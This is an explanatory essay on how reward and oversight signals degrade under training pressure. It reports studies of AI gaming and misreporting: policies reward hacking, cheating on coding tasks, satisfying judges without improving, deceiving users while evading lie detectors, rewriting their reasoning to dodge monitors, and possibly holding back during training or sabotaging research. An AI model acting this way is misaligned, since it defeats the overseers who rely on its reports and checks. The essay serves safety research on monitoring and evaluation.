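Karwowski and colleagues tested the rule in small simulated worlds, such as grids that an agent has to cross. Without the rule, true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of experiments. The rule prevented every fall, but on average it lost 10% to 44% of the reward, depending on the type of world. This loss occurs because the rule stops training as soon as any true reward within the assumed angle could start to fall. If the real angle is larger than the developer assumed, the policy may end up as bad as one trained without the rule.

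That last condition makes the rule hard to use for language models. The angle depends on every possible output, including those that training has not yet produced, so a test on ordinary outputs cannot put a limit on it. Suppose a reward model's average error on a test distribution is ε, and an output has probability *p* in that distribution. The error on that output can be as large as ε/*p*. If the average error is 0.001 points and the output appears once in a million samples, the error on that output could be 1,000 points, and a policy could learn to write it every time.

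In 2024, Lukas Fluri and colleagues proved a general version of this. They measured regret, the amount by which a policy falls short of the best achievable one. A sufficiently low average error guarantees low regret, but for any fixed error there are data distributions on which the trained policy can have high regret. For long texts, the required error is too low to achieve because every output is extremely improbable.

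These worst-case results rule out a guarantee based on benchmark accuracy alone, but they do not show that failure is likely. The judge that Agnihotri and Kapoor tested held up well without any proof that it would. A developer who insisted on a guarantee would have to give up learned signals almost entirely, which is sensible only where a single failure would be intolerable.

### Accepting errors where each one is cheap

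If no single mistake matters much, developers can tolerate some errors and correct the policy as they go. Christiano (2021), in *Low-stakes alignment*, calls a situation low-stakes if people care only about a system's average behaviour over periods much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain. Let ρ be the most that one decision can cost, *k* the number of decisions before retraining takes effect, and *T* the total number of decisions. The goal is for the total loss, compared with a well-behaved system, to grow no faster than

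ρ*k*√*T*.

The average loss per decision then shrinks as 1/√*T*, where *T* is the number of decisions, so a hundred times as many decisions reduce it by a factor of ten. When its tasks change, the policy may do badly for a while, but retraining on the new tasks corrects it before the damage adds up. The standard proof does not cover neural networks, although Christiano expects something similar to hold for them.

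This argument assumes a perfect signal. Buhl and colleagues add a term for a signal that leaves a share ε′ of decisions wrong, which makes the total loss

ρ*k*√*T* + ρε′*T*.

The average loss per decision now stays at or above about ρε′, however long training continues. Retraining can correct a policy that is out of date for its tasks, but it cannot correct errors that the signal keeps rewarding. If 5% of decisions are wrong and each error costs at most $2, the lasting loss is at most 10 cents per decision. If each error can cost up to $20,000, the lasting loss can be as high as $1,000 per decision.

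Buhl and colleagues apply this reasoning in a safety case for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company. The agent works in an offline datacentre for about 12 hours, sends back a report, and is reset before the next run. Developers train it through debate and keep training it during use. Since nobody knows which errors the signal misses, the researchers assume that every missed error is as harmful as possible. They then ask whether the agent could make enough of these errors in one run to sabotage the research.

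In a hypothetical example, an agent that takes 1,000 actions per run with an error rate of 1% can take about 10 bad actions, which is too few for sabotage that requires 20. If the signal degrades until the error rate is 3%, the agent can take about 30, which is enough. Evaluators can therefore derive a limit on degradation from the number of errors a setting can tolerate.

Buhl and colleagues do not think anyone can make this argument convincingly with current techniques. For one thing, developers have no reliable way to show that a policy isn't holding back during training, and holding back would leave its worst behaviour uncorrected. The argument also fails where a few errors can do great harm, because retraining would come too late. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises many alignment safety cases for justifying a finished system, whereas safety cases in established industries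 guide the reduction of hazards throughout a system's life. An error rate measured once before release would have the same weakness, since the signal can degrade afterwards.

Low stakes per decision also don't rule out serious harm. Christiano points out that a situation can deteriorate "in a thousand tiny pieces" that people do not understand. Somebody therefore has to be able to measure the average across decisions. In the experiments by Zhou and Wang, every decision was trivial, and the policies still learned to satisfy the judge without becoming more correct. This counts against one commenter's later claim on the post that the low-stakes problem is practically solved.

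### Comparing a signal with the next best one

Developers who reject a signal will usually train with another one, so asking which available signal produces the best policy may make more sense than choosing a threshold for acceptable degradation. This approach also fits Plesner and colleagues' finding that agreement with a stronger judge does not reliably identify the best grader for training.

Developers should include the starting policy among the options they compare, because some signals leave a policy worse than no training would. Otherwise, they may choose the best of several poor signals. They should also compare signals at the pressure they plan to use, since the ranking can change with pressure. Suppose two signals follow the best-of-n formula from earlier, one with *a* = 1.2 and *b* = 0.4 and the other with *a* = 1 and *b* = 0.25. The first gives a better policy up to about 1.8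 nats, and the second gives a better one beyond that.

The kind of error a verifier makes matters as well as the number of errors. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) found that policies exploited verifiers that tended to accept incorrect work, while verifiers that tended to reject correct work only weakened the training signal. The paper advises developers to prefer the overly strict kind if they have to choose. The advice is plausible, but most of the evidence comes from one family of tasks and one 4-billion-parameter model.

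*Checking the Checkers* describes two verifiers that illustrate the choice. One, a language model tested on mathematics problems, accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of right ones. The other, the reward model AceMath-7B-RM, accepted only 2.0% of wrong answers but rejected 39.2% of right ones. The two look similar for training, because a right answer is more likely to pass than a wrong one by 50 percentage points with the language model and 59 with AceMath. They differ much more as filters on finished work. If half of all answers are right, about 71% of those the language model accepts are right, compared with 97% for AceMath. The figures come from different sets of answers, so they don't show which verifier is better overall.

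A signal can thus train the best policy of those compared and still be poor at checking the trained policies' outputs. Developers who need to both train policies and check their outputs may want a different signal for each.

### Keeping some signals out of training

A policy optimizes for whatever developers reward, so some researchers argue for keeping certain signals out of training and using them only as checks. The policy then learns nothing from those signals, which gives a developer with a good detector of harmful behaviour a reason to train on it, and some do. According to xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026), a language model judges how severe any undesirable behaviour is during training, and the company lowers the reward accordingly. If the same judge then counted the remaining cases, a low count could mean either that the behaviour had stopped or that the judge no longer recognized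 it.

This problem is most acute for monitors that read a policy's reasoning and detectors that look for lies in its internal activity. Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, describe earlier work by Baker and colleagues (2025), who penalized a policy when a monitor found signs of planned cheating in its reasoning. The reasoning changed so that it stopped triggering the monitor. Cundy and Gleave themselves used a lie detector to help label training data. Some of the resulting policies were mostly honest, while others deceived users more than 85% of the time and evaded the detector. A more accurate detector, less exploration and a stronger penalty for moving away from the original policy all favoured honesty. Training on a detector can therefore work, but the developer needs another way to check whether it did.

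*Steering RL Training*, a benchmark of methods against reward hacking, found that penalties from a monitor with access to the ground truth stopped the hacking, and that the policy performed at least as well as one trained where hacking was impossible. This is evidence in favour of training on monitors, but this monitor was always right, so the policy had no errors to exploit. The result supports penalizing bad behaviour when developers can identify it reliably, and they seldom can for the behaviour that worries them most.

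A signal left out of the reward can still degrade if the reward is faulty. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) trained policies on three tasks with faulty rewards and found that their reasoning became less useful for detecting the resulting hacking. A second AI judge isn't much of a backup either, since *Checking the Checkers* cites a finding that the errors of nine leading judges overlap so much that together they are worth about two independent votes.

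Some of the damage may be reversible. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, rewarded policies for reasoning that carries more information about the final output, without using any monitor's verdicts. Before this training, one programming policy cheated on 86% of tasks, and a monitor caught only 1.4% of the cases. Afterward, the policy cheated on 27% of tasks and the monitor caught 37% of the cases with few false alarms, though it still missed most of the cheating.

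On balance, there is a strong case for keeping at least one oversight signal out of training. If developers can reserve only one, it should be the one they will use to decide whether to release the model. They should also consult it sparingly, because repeatedly selecting models based on it makes it less reliable, as training on it would.

### Choosing a pass rule

Developers can turn these arguments into rules that a signal must satisfy. They should set the thresholds before the test, because it is easy to find reasons to accept a result after a costly run.

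The easiest rule to justify is that final quality must exceed starting quality. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines reward hacking relative to a base policy, which makes the starting policy a natural threshold. But the rule is weak, because a policy could lose nearly everything it had gained and still pass. Under the best-of-n formula, quality returns to its starting level only at four times the KL at which it peaks.

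A stricter rule keeps the planned pressure below the peak by some margin. To see how much gain this loses, suppose a best-of-n curve has *a* = 1, and the tester knows only that *b* lies between 0.20 and 0.30. The peak is then between 2.8 and 6.3 nats. The table gives the gain at four stopping points, with its share of the best possible gain in brackets.

| Stopping point (nats) | Outputs per prompt | Gain if *b* = 0.20 | Gain if *b* = 0.25 | Gain if *b* = 0.30 |
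|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | about 4 | 0.69 (56%) | 0.66 (66%) | 0.63 (75%) |
| 2.8 | about 43 | 1.11 (89%) | 0.97 (97%) | 0.83 (100%) |
| 4.0 | about 150 | 1.20 (96%) | 1.00 (100%) | 0.80 (96%) |
| 6.3 | about 1,400 | 1.25 (100%) | 0.94 (94%) | 0.63 (75%) |

Stopping at 2.8 nats, the lowest plausible peak, keeps about 97% of the best gain if *b* is 0.25 and at least 89% whichever plausible value is right. Going to 6.3 nats risks losing a quarter of it. Stopping at 2.8 nats is also better than stopping at 4, even though 4 nats would be the best compromise on these figures alone, losing at most 4% whichever value is right. The extra gain is small, and 4 nats takes more than three times as many outputs. It also gives up margin that matters if the ground truth shares some of the signal's errors, because the real peak then comes earlier than the measured one. A more cautious budget of 0.7 nats,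 a quarter of the lowest plausible peak, gives up between a quarter and almost half of the possible gain. It makes sense if the tester doubts the whole curve.

Both of these rules concern the policy's quality. Developers who also use the signal to check outputs need a floor on its discrimination, which is how well it separates right outputs from wrong ones. A simple measure is the share of right outputs it accepts minus the share of wrong outputs it accepts. Developers have to calculate this from the policy's current outputs, graded in an audit. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* recommends a similar step before training, using an AI judge only after its rankings have passed an exact check on separate data.

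A limit on how fast discrimination declines can warn developers before the signal reaches the floor. If discrimination has fallen from 0.85 to 0.55 over 1,000 steps and the floor is 0.50, they have about 170 steps left at that rate. Kenton and colleagues consider keeping the judge stable more important in practice than the small gain in peak accuracy from debate. Even a slow decline may not give developers enough warning, though, because some policies adopt a new trick within a few dozen steps.

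None of these rules takes account of what an error costs. For that, developers need a ceiling on the number of harmful errors that the signal lets through, which is

outputs × share wrong × false positive rate × share of those errors that are harmful.

The last factor is hard to estimate. Buhl and colleagues think it plausible that people make fewer mistakes about severe errors than about minor ones, but they assume the worst in the safety case. A developer without good evidence should do the same and set the factor to 1.

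### One signal in two uses

Suppose a policy produces 10,000 outputs a day, of which 5% are wrong. A signal with a false positive rate of 10% accepts 50 of the 500 errors. If training raises that rate to 40%, the signal accepts 200. Making fewer errors does not necessarily make up for this. If training also cut the share of wrong outputs from 10% to 5%, the number of accepted errors would still double, from 100 to 200.

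Suppose one company uses this policy and signal to draft text, and another uses them to approve irreversible actions, such as deleting records. The signal accepts 95% of correct outputs throughout. The limits in the table are also invented.

| Rule | Result of the test | Drafting text | Approving irreversible actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure below the lowest plausible peak | 5 nats, with the peak at 8 or later | Pass | Pass |
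| Final quality above the start | 95% right, up from 90% | Pass | Pass |
| Discrimination of at least 0.50 | 0.55 | Pass | Pass |
| Decline of at most 0.05 per 100 steps | 0.03 | Pass | Pass |
| Ceiling on accepted errors per day | 200 | Pass (limit 500) | Fail (limit 1) |

If an editor needs five minutes to correct each accepted error, correcting 200 errors a day takes about 17 hours of editing, or six seconds per draft across 10,000 drafts. The corrections also give the developers new labels for retraining, which is how Christiano's low-stakes setting is supposed to work.

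For the irreversible actions, the signal was inadequate even before training. To let through at most one error a day, it would need a false positive rate of at most 0.2%. To show with 95% confidence that it meets this limit, auditors would have to test it on about 1,500 wrong outputs and find that it accepts none of them. If 5% of outputs are wrong, they would have to grade about 30,000 to find that many.

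The second company could look for a stricter signal, but one with AceMath-7B-RM's error rates would let through 10 errors a day, which is still too many, and would reject about 3,700 correct actions. Changing how the company acts on approvals may be easier. If it held each deletion for a week and kept a copy, people could reverse most mistakes, and a much higher error rate would be tolerable. A person or an exact check would need to make the final decision on any action the company cannot delay or reverse.
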